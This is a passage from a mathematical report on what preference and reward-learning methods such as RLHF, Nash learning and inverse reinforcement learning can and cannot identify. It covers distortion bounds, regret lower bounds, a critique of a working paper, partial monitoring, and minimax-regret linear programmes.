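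These limits do not grow with the number of answers, unlike those in earlier work on voting. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for voters who rank m options without noise, so the rankings contain no information about strength of preference. Gölz and colleagues report that even randomised rules in that setting have a distortion of at least order √m when each voter's utilities are normalised. The best deterministic rule is plurality, which counts only first choices and has a distortion of order m². Borda's distortion has no upper limit. The same difficulty returns in the Bradley-Terry model as b grows and the noise disappears.

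Alipour and Goyal show that noise also reverses the ranking of some voting rules. Copeland's rule, which picks the option that beats the most rivals by majority, has the same upper limit on distortion as Borda. Rules that use only first choices do worse. Suppose everyone values A slightly and the other 99 options at nothing. With noisy choices, each option is the first choice of about 1 per cent of people, so picking a random person's first choice selects A only about 1 per cent of the time, which gives a distortion near 100. With enough people, A would beat every other option in pairwise comparisons.

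### When the model must stay close to its starting point

Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from its starting point, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Gölz and colleagues prove that under such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in b. In their example, a tiny minority values only B. The main text gives the minority's share as of order e^b, which would exceed 1, so the exponent appears to be missing a minus sign. The appendix gives the share as 10/(10 + e^b), which is about 0.045 per cent for b = 10.

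| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.09995 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |

C beats both A and B almost every time. B beats C in 5.0 comparisons out of 10,000, mainly because of the minority, and A beats C in 3.5. A beats B 73 per cent of the time. If the sampling draws C 10,000 times as often as A or B, comparisons with C far outnumber those between A and B. B then wins a larger share of its comparisons than A does, so RLHF gives B a higher reward.

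If the model were free to output C, this mistake would do no harm, since C has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model outputs A and B with probability almost 1/2 each and C hardly ever. A divergence limit of 1 then lets training move almost all the probability to A or to B, but very little to C. RLHF moves it to B, which gives an average utility of about 0.00045. A policy that outputs A gets about 0.1, which is 220 times as much. Nash learning has a distortion of at most 5.00 here, because its equilibrium depends directly on how A does against B.

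The ratio in this example is about e^b/(10b), so it is alarming only when b is large. At b = 5 it is 3.0, less than the 3.48 that RLHF can reach without any constraint. The starting model must also be extremely unlikely to output C. If it outputs C with probability p, the proof shows that the trained model does so with probability at most 2/ln(1/p). This bound is below one in 10,000 only if p is below e^(−20,000). A more careful calculation would allow a larger p, but p would still have to be tiny.

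The example also needs comparisons that focus on an answer the starting model almost never gives. Developers avoid this mismatch if they draw both answers in each pair from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave RLHF's distortion open for that case, with only the lower bound from the setting without a constraint. They prove that if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any b, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

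They see a similar risk in leaderboards that fit a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from many users. On Chatbot Arena, the pairs are not independent draws, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. The result does not show that the actual ranking is badly wrong. Whether it is would depend on the users' utilities and the pairs they saw.

### Several answers from each person

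When each person answers two or more comparisons, Gölz and colleagues prove their lower bound only for methods that pick a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option by majority, with probability at most 1/m. Borda and Nash learning both meet this condition. In the proof, they raise ε slightly for the majority, so that A becomes a Condorcet loser by a narrow margin but is still the best option on average. So the bound does not cover any method that could find A from the pattern of each person's answers, which the additional answers might make possible.

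In the tied population, two answers per person can reveal which option is A. Suppose b = 5 and ε = 0.01, each person compares A with two other options, and the noise in the two answers is independent. A person then chooses A both times with probability 25.6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for two independent coin tosses. This difference is detectable with enough people.

Two answers from each person are not enough to tell whether A is the best option or the worst. In a mirrored population, 2.5 per cent of people value A at 0 and every other option at 1, while the rest value A at 0.01 and every other option at 0. Every pattern of two answers has the same probability as in the original population, but A is worth 0.0098 on average and each other option 0.0247. Averaging over the two populations shows that every method still has a distortion of at least 1.43, without any condition on Condorcet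 losers. A third answer distinguishes these two populations. In the original, people choose A three times in a row with probability 13.7 per cent and reject it three times with probability 13.1 per cent, and in the mirrored population these figures are swapped.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many answers per person are enough, in general, to rank options by average utility. Let p be the probability that a given person chooses x over y. If each person compares the two d times, the data determine at most the population averages of p, p², …, p^d. The difference in average utility is the average of ln(p/(1 − p))/b, which is not a polynomial in p. Two populations can therefore have the same d averages but differ in which option has the higher average utility. The largest difference in average utility that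 can remain hidden shrinks exponentially with d, so ranking options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ takes a number of answers per person proportional to ln(1/Δ).

To show that this many are enough, Aiyer and Shao write a person's difference in utility as a series:

u(x) − u(y) = (1/b) × [(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + ...].

The probability that a person chooses x in k comparisons in a row is p^k, so runs of identical answers give an estimate of each term. The error from stopping after d terms falls exponentially with d, though the rate depends heavily on b. With b = 5 and Δ = 0.1, the proof's error bound requires one person to compare the same pair about 380 times.

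Few people need to answer so often. One of their methods draws the number of questions for each person at random, so that most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times. It gives the later terms more weight to compensate. In a simulation with five options, the average never exceeded 2.24 answers per person. Their simplest method, which estimates each person's utilities within the allowed range and averages them, needs a number of answers proportional to 1/Δ², because forcing estimates into the range biases them.

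All of this assumes that each repeated answer is a new random draw. A person who remembers the first answer and repeats it adds no information, and Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model. The analysis also assumes that b is known and the same for everyone, because choice frequencies do not determine the scale of a person's utilities when the noise level is unknown. Datasets with this many answers per person are also rare. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

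Researchers had already shown that pooled comparisons cannot identify the groups in a population. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) credits Zhao and Xia with a 2019 proof that mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not identifiable. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying the preferences of different annotators requires rankings of at least three answers. But *MoPLEx* (2026) reports that rankings of m answers can fail to identify k groups whenever m is at most 2k − 1, so three answers may not be enough even for two groups. However, a method that only needs the answer with the highest average utility does not have to identify the groups. Gölz and colleagues add a measure of how much utility can be lost because of the ambiguity.

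### Populations with more agreement

The tied population is a worst case, and groups of people with similar preferences allow better guarantees. Brodkey and colleagues measure disagreement by a shortfall R, which is the average utility people would get if each received their own favourite answer, minus the average utility of the best single policy for the whole group. They prove that if no allowed policy beats a given policy by majority within the group, the given policy's average utility is at most R × (distortion limit − 1) below that of the best single policy. Suppose b = 5, where the distortion limit is 2.53, and the best single policy gives the group 0.80 on average, while its members' favourites would give them 0.85. The shortfall is 0.05, so the loss is at most 0.05 × 1.53 = 0.077. The ratio of the best policy's average utility to the given policy's is then at most 1.11, far below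 the limit of 2.53.

Serving different answers to different groups can do better still. If half the users value only A and the other half value only B, any policy that treats all users alike earns 1/2 on average, while giving each half its favourite earns 1. Brodkey and colleagues give an algorithm that learns such a policy from one comparison per user. Given a list of groups, which may overlap, it attains the distortion limit within every group at once as the data grow. It needs to know which groups each user belongs to, during training and afterwards. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the original lower bound still applies.

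They tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. With b = 4, the highest distortion in any of six groups averaged 1.09 for their algorithm and 1.27 for Nash learning, while the theoretical limit is 2.07. A policy that served the four coffees equally often scored only 1.12 on the same measure, so there was little utility to lose in this dataset. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to a question while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. Giving each answer equally often scored 1.74, while with b = 4 the algorithm scored 1.06 and Nash learning 1.32.

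## Checking that a claimed bound is really about identification

A theorem can prove that every algorithm loses some true reward, even if the loss isn't caused by reward functions that the data can't distinguish. The loss may come from a small sample, a comparison with a policy that nobody could follow, or an option that the proof left out. The cause determines whether more data would help.

Five questions about the reward functions in the proof usually reveal the cause. They are easiest to answer in this order.

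1. Is the distribution of the observations the same under each reward function? Write out the probability of everything the algorithm sees. "The label favours a" is an observation. "The label favours the better action" is not, because the algorithm does not know which action is better. If the algorithm chooses its own questions, the probabilities must agree for every question it could ask. If each person answers several questions, they must agree for whole sets of answers. The tied population in the previous section and its mirror image pass this test with two answers per person but fail it with three.
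2. Does the bound stay above zero with infinite data? Fix the reward functions first, and then let the number of observations grow. Many proofs choose a harder problem for each sample size, as Rajaraman and colleagues did when they gave each rare state a probability of 1/(N + 1) for N demonstrations. Their bound holds at every N but shrinks as N grows.
3. Do the assumptions allow every reward function in the proof? Each one must respect the stated range of rewards and everything the algorithm knows about the person. A proof that needs a reward of 100 establishes nothing about a task whose rewards lie between −1 and 1.
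4. Is there a safe action? If the algorithm may decline a task, ask for help or copy an expert, the proof has to consider policies that do so. A safe action worth 0.6 raised the guarantee in the two-action case from 0.5 to 0.6.
5. Is the benchmark attainable? Imagine telling the algorithm the true reward, and calculate the regret it would still have. In the earlier example where half the users value only A and half value only B, a policy that treats everyone alike falls 1/2 short of giving everyone their favourite, even with no uncertainty about the reward.

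A bound that fails the second test can still be correct and useful, but it is a bound on how much data an algorithm needs.

### When the data differ slightly

The averaging argument requires the data to have exactly the same distribution under each reward function. For two equally weighted reward functions, Le Cam's two-point method extends the argument to distributions that differ slightly.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some event is certain under one and impossible under the other.

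The separation s of two reward functions r1 and r2 is the smallest sum of regrets under r1 and r2 that any policy can achieve. Let M(r) be the highest return any policy can achieve under r. Since returns are linear in the reward, s = M(r1) + M(r2) − 2M(r̄), where r̄ is the equally weighted mean of r1 and r2. In the two-action case, s is 1.

Let P1 and P2 be the distributions of the complete data under r1 and r2. The proof takes four steps.

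1. For each possible data set D, let m(D) be the smaller of P1(D) and P2(D). These numbers add up to 1 − TV.
2. Whatever policy the algorithm outputs after seeing D, its regrets under r1 and r2 add up to at least s.
3. The algorithm's average regret under r1 weights each data set by P1(D), and its average regret under r2 weights it by P2(D). Regret is never negative, so replacing both weights with m(D) cannot raise either average. The two averages therefore add up to at least s(1 − TV).
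4. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. Hence

worst-case regret ≥ (s/2) × (1 − TV).

The bound equals the earlier one for indistinguishable rewards with equal weights when TV is 0, and it is close to 0 when TV is close to 1.

Suppose that in the two-action case each label independently favours a with probability 0.55 if a is better and 0.45 if b is better. The table shows how the bound changes with the number of labels.

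| Labels | Total variation distance | Worst-case regret is at least | Simpler bound, e^(−D)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.0008 | 0.0000000005 |

Following the majority of the labels, and breaking ties with a coin toss, achieves exactly the regret in the third column. If the bias were zero, every entry in that column would be 0.5.

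The total variation distance (TV) is hard to calculate for complicated data, so published proofs often use the shortcut in the last column. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality implies that 1 − TV is at least e^(−D)/2, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two data distributions. For independent labels, D is the number of labels times the divergence for one label, which is about 0.020 here. The resulting bound is valid but can be far too low, so a tiny bound does not mean that an algorithm can achieve a tiny regret.

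The calculation also shows why the reader fixes the reward functions first in the second question. With 10,000 labels and a bias of 0.005, the bound is again about 0.16. If we know only that a judge is right more than half the time, then for any number of labels there is some possible judge whose labels are almost useless, and the worst-case regret stays at 1/2. The data still identify the better action, because enough labels from any particular judge reveal it.

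A Bradley-Terry judge is less of a problem, because a small bias then means a small difference in value. At the usual noise level, a bias of 0.05 corresponds to a difference in value of 0.20, so the regret after 100 labels is at least about 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032. A bias of 0.005 corresponds to a difference of 0.02, so the lower bound after 10,000 labels is about 0.0032. Proofs use this scaling to derive the familiar rate of one over the square root of the sample size.

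### A claimed exponential barrier

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper that invites critique, claims an exponential bound for biased feedback. In its model, feedback is biased in a fraction α of situations, called hard. Two possible worlds, + and −, disagree about which action is better in the hard situations. In all other situations, the two worlds have the same rewards and labels are fair coin tosses.

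The abstract compares such feedback to a broken compass that points the wrong way in certain regions. Gaikwad claims that any algorithm needs exponentially many samples to tell the two worlds apart, unless it has a "calibration oracle" that identifies the hard situations.

The first check is to write out the label probabilities. In the version of 15 September 2025, a label in a hard situation favours the truly better action with probability 1/2 + ε in world + and 1/2 − ε in world −. If a is better in world + and b is better in world −, then labels in world − favour b with probability 1/2 − ε and therefore favour a with probability 1/2 + ε, the same as in world +.

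| Assumption about the labels | Chance of favouring a in world + | Chance of favouring a in world − |
|---|---|---|
| As the paper defines them | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 + ε |
| They favour the better action in both worlds | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε |

Under the paper's definition, the two worlds are therefore indistinguishable. If 60 per cent of labels favour a, then a may be better and the judge slightly more accurate than chance, or b may be better and the judge slightly less accurate than chance. No amount of data can settle which is true. This is a mild form of the ambiguity between a person who pursues a goal and one who pursues its opposite.

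The paper's lower bound on regret is still true under this definition, but it is much too low. Let γ be the average reward lost by following the other world's optimal policy. The theorem says that the worst-case regret after n labels is at least

(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε).

Here κ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between labels with probabilities 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε. The proof gets these two probabilities by tracking whether a label favours the better action, something the algorithm cannot observe. Suppose α = 0.05, ε = 0.1, and the better action is worth 1 more in every hard situation, so γ = 0.05. After 1,000 labels the formula gives 0.0002. The actual minimax regret is γ/2 = 0.025 after any number of labels, and tossing a coin in hard situations achieves it.

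The positive result for the oracle fails under the same definition. Gaikwad proposes collecting labels only in flagged situations and following the majority. But the majority favours a in both worlds, so this procedure is always wrong in one of them. The flag shows where the labels may favour the wrong action, but the algorithm would also need to know whether they do.

The proofs work if labels favour the better action with probability 1/2 + ε in both worlds, as in the second row of the table. The labels are then noisy but right on average, so the problem is ordinary noise. Hard situations are then the only ones where the labels contain any information.

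Even then, the theorem does not establish an exponential barrier. The abstract gives the required number of samples as exp(nαε²), although n is itself the number of samples. In the theorem, the exponential has a minus sign, so the bound shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate. With the same values of α and ε, the theorem rules out reducing the regret to 1 per cent of γ with fewer than about 800 labels, and halving that target raises the minimum by only about 170 labels. Gaikwad's procedure with the oracle uses about 4,600 queries for the 1 per cent target, so the two results do not show that the oracle reduces the amount of data needed.

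An algorithm without the oracle can also tell the two worlds apart in this version of the problem. Suppose that in every hard situation, a is better in world + and b is better in world −. The algorithm can count the labels from all situations, including the uninformative ones. Overall, a label favours a with probability 1/2 + αε in world + and 1/2 − αε in world −, so by the standard concentration inequality about 92,000 labels are enough. That is twenty times as many as with the oracle, but this factor grows only as 1/α.

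The fourth check suggests a better use for the flag. An appendix to the paper adds an action that refers the decision to a human, with a penalty of c. If the human always answers correctly, referring every hard situation gives a loss of αc, whatever the labels mean. With α = 0.05 and c = 0.2, this is 0.01, compared with 0.025 for the coin toss. So knowing where the feedback is unreliable can help even when the labels from those situations are useless.

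The paper also contains a bound that fails the fifth check. For three goals that favour three different actions in some situations, the paper proves that any policy falls short of the optimum for at least one goal. This is true even if all three goals are known exactly, because no policy can take three actions at once. The loss comes from a conflict between the goals, so no evidence about rewards could reduce it.

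### Estimating the whole consistent set

Some theorems about inverse reinforcement learning are explicitly about sample size. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) ask how much data an algorithm needs to estimate an optimal expert's consistent set. Their algorithm may choose any state and action, then observe where the action leads and what the expert would do in the chosen state.

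They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one. To calculate it, take each reward function in either set, find the closest one in the other set, and record the distance between them. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance recorded. An estimate is good if it is within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ. In a task with S states, A actions and H steps, any algorithm needs a number of observations of at least order

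(H³SA/ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S).

Halving the permitted error quadruples this number, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight. Greater confidence increases it only slightly when there are many states. With 20 states, for example, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds only 10 per cent. Metelli and colleagues also show that sampling every state and action equally often achieves the bound up to logarithmic factors.

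This bound fails the second check. With unlimited data, the error in the estimated set falls to zero, but the set does not shrink to a single reward function. In the closed-exit example, an algorithm can estimate the consistent set perfectly and still have a minimax regret of 1/2. In the original environment, an algorithm with a poor estimate of the set can have no regret, because it can copy an optimal expert without estimating rewards.

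Metelli and colleagues also describe a case in which a small error about the environment greatly changes the set of compatible rewards. Suppose rewards may depend only on the state, and an expert chooses between two actions. One leads to a left room or a right room with equal probability. The other, which the expert takes, leads to the left room with probability 0.501 and otherwise to the right room. The expert's choice then implies that the left room is worth at least as much as the right one. If the probability were 0.499, the same choice would imply that the right room is worth at least as much as the left one.

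The two consistent sets stay the same distance apart however close these probabilities are to 1/2. For this pair, about a million observed moves would identify the right set with a probability of about 98 per cent, and a closer pair would require more. As with the judge of unknown accuracy, no single sample size is enough for every case, though enough data will settle any one of them. Picking the wrong set matters little in the original environment, where both actions reach the two rooms almost equally often, but it could matter a great deal if the robot later had to choose a room directly.

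### Sources with a limited amount of error

A single theorem can combine a loss from small samples with a loss from rewards that the data cannot distinguish. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves such a theorem for an algorithm that learns from M sources of feedback, such as human judges or automated evaluators. In each of K episodes, the algorithm carries out a task once, and every source compares the result with a run of a fixed reference policy.

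An ideal judge would prefer the algorithm's run with some probability. Each source may deviate from that probability, but its deviations over all K episodes add up to at most ω. Regret here means the ideal judge's probability of preferring the best policy's run to the reference run, minus the same probability for the algorithm's run, summed over episodes. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward, Shi and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order

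max{√(K/M), ω},

and that their own algorithm achieves order √(K/M) + ω when the transition probabilities are known.

The term √(K/M) is the part of the loss caused by a shortage of data. Its proof assumes perfect sources and shrinks the gap between the best action and the others as K and M grow. Doubling the number of judges reduces this part of the loss by about 30 per cent.

The term ω comes from rewards that the data cannot distinguish, and its proof needs only two actions. The ideal judge prefers the better action to the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ, and the worse one with probability 1/2. Every source answers by tossing a fair coin, so the labels have the same distribution whichever action is better. Averaged over the two cases, the algorithm therefore chooses the worse action half the time. A source deviates by Δ only when the algorithm takes the better action, so setting Δ =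 ω/K keeps the total deviation within the limit, provided Δ is at most 1/4.

With 10,000 episodes and ω = 100, Δ is 0.01, and every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least 50. Adding judges does not change this bound, because they may all have the same fault.

A different pair of rewards gives a stronger bound. In this pair, the ideal judge prefers the better action with probability 1/2 + Δ and the worse one with probability 1/2 − Δ, while the sources still answer by coin toss. The total deviation is still at most 100, but each mistake now loses twice as much reward, so the bound rises to 100. With ten actions, only one of which is good, it rises to 180. The choice of reward functions in a proof therefore affects the size of the bound as well as its validity.

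Whether the second term persists depends on how fast the permitted error ω grows with the number of episodes K. If ω stays at 100, the average loss per episode falls to zero as K increases. If each label may be wrong by 0.05 on average, ω is 0.05K, and the original two-action proof gives a loss of at least 0.025 in every episode, however long the algorithm runs.

When the algorithm must also learn the transition probabilities, its guarantee contains another term, of order √K, that adding judges does not reduce. All the judges evaluate the same run, so they provide no extra observations of how the environment behaves.

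Shi and colleagues also describe a method that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased. In some cases its regret is of order ω√K, which is of order 1,000 when K = 10,000 and ω = 10. Their own algorithm has a regret of order 110 or less for the same values, so the larger regret is a weakness of the pooling method and doesn't limit what other algorithms can achieve. However, their algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and its guarantee may fail if the true error exceeds that limit.

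### Decisions that repeat

When an algorithm makes the same kind of decision many times, it can sometimes give up reward in one round to get information for later rounds. *Partial monitoring* is the standard model of this problem. In each of T rounds, the algorithm chooses an action and the environment independently chooses an outcome. The action and outcome determine a loss and a signal. The algorithm knows in advance which loss and signal each action-outcome pair produces, but during play it sees only the signal. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

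*Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) uses a game called costly matching pennies. The algorithm can guess heads or tails, in which case it loses 1 if it is wrong and does not learn the outcome. It can instead look at the coin, which reveals the outcome but always incurs a loss of c.

Suppose first that the algorithm cannot look, so it has only two actions. If the coin may show heads in every round or tails in every round, this is the original two-action case repeated T times, so every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least T/2. Guessing at random achieves this bound, and playing longer does not reduce the average loss.

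Two conditions determine how fast regret grows in other games. Two actions are neighbours if each is optimal for some range of outcome probabilities and the two ranges share a boundary.

A game is globally observable if signals can reveal the difference in loss between any two neighbours. For neighbours a and b, there must be a function w such that, for every outcome x,

loss(a, x) − loss(b, x) = the sum over all actions c of w(c, signal(c, x)).

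A game is locally observable if this equation holds using only the signals from a and b. Lattimore and Szepesvári state this simpler version for games in which no action is optimal only on such a boundary.

The two-action game is not globally observable. The signal never changes, so the right-hand side has the same value for heads and tails, but the difference in loss is −1 for one and 1 for the other. The table shows what happens when the learner can see the outcome by incurring a loss, for different sizes of that loss.

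| Price of looking, c | Observability | Growth of minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Looking is always optimal | None |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | Local | √T |
| Above 1/2, up to 1 | Global but not local | T^(2/3) |
| Looking is impossible | Neither | T |

When c is below 1/2, looking is itself the best action if the outcome is uncertain enough. Looking is therefore a neighbour of both guessing heads and guessing tails, and in each pair it provides the signal needed to compare the two actions. Suppose two neighbours differ in loss by δ. The algorithm needs about 1/δ² rounds to find out which is better and loses at most δ in each, for a total of about 1/δ. It also cannot lose more than δT over T rounds. The smaller of the two bounds is largest when δ = 1/√T, where both equal √T.

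When c is above 1/2, looking is never the best action, and the two guesses are the neighbouring actions. The algorithm can get information only by taking an action it knows to be inferior. If it looks m times, it loses reward proportional to m and can estimate the difference between the guesses to within about 1/√m. An error of that size loses about T/√m over the remaining rounds. The two losses balance when m is about T^(2/3).

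Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T/2 is 500,000. In the first two classes, the average loss per round falls to zero as T grows, so the loss comes from a shortage of data. Only games without global observability have the kind of loss this report calls a failure of identification.

Every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of these four classes. According to *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced such games in 2001 and showed that regret grows in proportion to T whenever global observability fails. Bartók and colleagues call games without global observability hopeless. The classification need not hold when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa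 and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) reports that regret can then grow roughly as T^p for any p from 1/2 to 1.

*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) studies a version with linear rewards, which is closer to reward learning. Each action has a list of features x and a reward x·θ, where θ is an unknown list of weights. The algorithm never observes the reward. It sees only noisy measurements of weighted sums of the entries of θ, and the coefficients in those sums depend on the action it takes. The game is globally observable if, for any two actions, the difference between their features is a linear combination of the lists of coefficients available across all actions.

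If this condition fails for some pair of actions, there is a list of weights v that makes one action better than the other but does not affect any measurement. The weights v and −v therefore produce identical data and form a reversed pair of the kind used earlier. This is why comparing only answers of equal length left the weight on length unknown in an earlier example.

Relative feedback can be enough to keep regret low. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe a game in which an algorithm chooses two items each round and incurs the sum of their losses, but observes only the difference between the two losses. This game is locally observable, so regret grows only as √T. The algorithm can compare any two choices without knowing any item's absolute loss.

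Di Gennaro and colleagues also credit Rustichini with a modified definition of regret that allows meaningful guarantees even in hopeless games. In the two-action game, for example, one could compare the algorithm's total loss with T/2, the lowest total loss that anyone could guarantee without seeing the coin. Guessing uniformly at random then has no regret, although it is still wrong half the time.

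## Choosing the policy with the best guarantee

The averaging argument limits how much true reward any algorithm can guarantee, but a designer also needs a policy that reaches the limit. For a finite list of reward functions, the designer can find such a policy by solving a linear programme, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves large linear programmes quickly.

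### Two linear programmes

The unknowns are a policy's visit frequencies. Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The policy's return under a reward function r is the sum of f(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, written f·r. The list of reward functions is r1, ..., rk, and M(ri) is the highest return achievable under ri.

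| | Guaranteed reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Maximise z | Minimise z |
| For each reward function ri | f·ri ≥ z | M(ri) − f·ri ≤ z |
| For each state s | Visits to s = starts in s + γ × arrivals in s | The same |
| For each state and action | f(s, a) ≥ 0 | The same |

In the left column, the constraints in the first of these rows keep z from exceeding the policy's return under any function on the list, so the largest possible z is the best guaranteed reward. In the right column, they keep z from falling below the policy's regret under any function, so the smallest possible z is the minimax regret. Each M(ri) is a fixed number that the designer finds beforehand by solving an ordinary planning problem.

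The constraint for each state ensures that a policy could produce the frequencies. Visits to s are the sum of f(s, a) over actions, and arrivals are the sum of P(s | s′, a′) × f(s′, a′) over every state s′ and action a′, where P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. Without the constraint, a robot could collect the kitchen's reward without walking there. Any frequencies that satisfy the constraints come from a policy that takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total visits to s. In a task with a fixed number of steps, f has a separate entry for each step and there is no discounting.

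The designer can instead optimise the ratio by maximising z subject to f·ri ≥ z × M(ri) for every reward function ri. For pooled comparisons, Nash learning attains the best worst-case ratio without needing a list of reward functions.

Software for linear programmes also reports a multiplier for each constraint. The multipliers on the reward constraints are, up to sign, the weights in the averaging argument. Since that argument is exact for a finite list, anyone can use these weights to check that no policy has a better guarantee.

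### When the two aims disagree

Suppose action a has reward 1 under r1 and 0 under r2, while action b has reward 0 under r1 and 0.5 under r2. A policy that picks a with probability p and b otherwise has expected reward p under r1 and 0.5(1 − p) under r2.

Raising p increases the return under r1 and lowers it under r2, so the smaller of the two returns is largest when they are equal. Solving p = 0.5(1 − p) gives p = 1/3, and the guaranteed reward is 1/3.

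The regret is 1 − p under r1 and 0.5 − 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5p under r2. These are equal at p = 2/3, where the worst-case regret is also 1/3. Both values are the best possible. If r1 has weight 1/3 and r2 has weight 2/3, each action has a mean reward of 1/3, so no policy can guarantee more than that. Knowing the true reward function would give a mean reward of 2/3, so every policy has a mean regret of 1/3, and its worst-case regret can't be lower.

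Each policy does badly by the other standard. The policy with p = 1/3 has a worst-case regret of 2/3, and the policy with p = 2/3 guarantees a return of only 1/6.

Guaranteed reward is the better aim when the return must not fall below some level. If a firm would close after earning less than 0.3, it should choose p = 1/3. But this aim requires zero reward to mean the same thing under each reward function. Adding 1 to both actions' rewards under r2 makes them worth 1 and 1.5, and always picking a then guarantees 1, the best possible. Data often don't determine such constants, for example when they consist of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Guaranteed reward then depends on the range someone has assumed for the constants. Adding a constant doesn't change regret, so the best p for regret is still 2/3.

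Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy does better under that function. In their simulations, which drew the true reward function at random, policies chosen by regret lost much less true reward than policies chosen by guaranteed reward. These simulations measured average performance, which neither criterion optimises directly.

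Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which other actions are available. Suppose we add an action c worth −10 under r1 and 2 under r2. This raises the highest possible reward under r2 to 2. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret now never picks a, and picks b about 96 per cent of the time and c otherwise, even though the rewards for a and b have not changed. The policy that maximises guaranteed reward still picks a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3. I would use regret when the data do not determine additive constants in the reward or when missed opportunities matter, and guaranteed reward when the scale has a real floor.

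### Infinite consistent sets

A consistent set usually contains infinitely many reward functions, so the programme would need infinitely many constraints. Even the corners of the set, described earlier, are often too numerous to list. Regan and Boutilier instead add constraints only as they turn out to matter, a method called constraint generation.

1. Start with a short list of reward functions from the set.
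2. Solve the linear programme for that list. Its value is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because the full set can only make matters worse.
3. Search the whole set for the reward function under which the resulting policy has the most regret. This regret is an upper bound on the minimax regret, because the policy achieves it.
4. If the two bounds are equal, stop. Otherwise, add the new reward function to the list and return to step 2.

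Suppose the consistent set contains r1, r2 and every weighted average of them, and the list starts with r1 alone. The programme picks a every time and reports a regret of 0. The search finds that this policy has a regret of 0.5 under r2, so the minimax regret is between 0 and 0.5. With r2 added to the list, the programme sets p = 2/3 and reports a regret of 1/3. The search finds no reward function with a larger regret, so the procedure stops with only two of the infinitely many functions on the list.

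The search in step 3 is easy for guaranteed reward, because finding the reward function that minimises a fixed policy's return is another linear programme. For regret, the search must find a reward function and the best rival policy together, and the rival's return is a product of these two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier handle this with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, which records whether the rival takes that action in that state. Their method is exact but slow, and they consider it practical only for small tasks. But the gap between the bounds shrinks quickly at first, so stopping early often gives a useful answer.

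A faster search lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. On random tasks, its average error in the minimax regret was well under 10 per cent, and a task with 90 states and 10 actions took less than three seconds. But this search can miss the worst reward function, so the value from step 2 no longer guarantees anything about the policy, although it is still a lower bound on the minimax regret. A designer who needs a guarantee should run the exact search on the final policy.

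Another approach is to consider only some of the policies. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) describes a linear programme by Xu and Mannor that mixes only nondominated policies, meaning those that are optimal under at least one reward function in the set. This works when the set contains every average of its members. In the earlier example, always taking the safe action worth 0.6 minimises worst-case regret, but that action is optimal only under the average of the two reward functions, so the programme would exclude it if the set contained only those two. There can be very many nondominated policies, and listing them remains difficult.

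### Choosing a medical treatment

Econometricians face the same problem when they choose treatments from incomplete evidence. Suppose an established treatment cures 50 per cent of patients. In a large trial of a new treatment, researchers could trace only 40 per cent of the patients, and 75 per cent of those had recovered. If none of the untraced patients recovered, the new treatment's cure rate is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. If all of them did, it is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. A larger trial with the same proportion of untraced patients would leave the same range.

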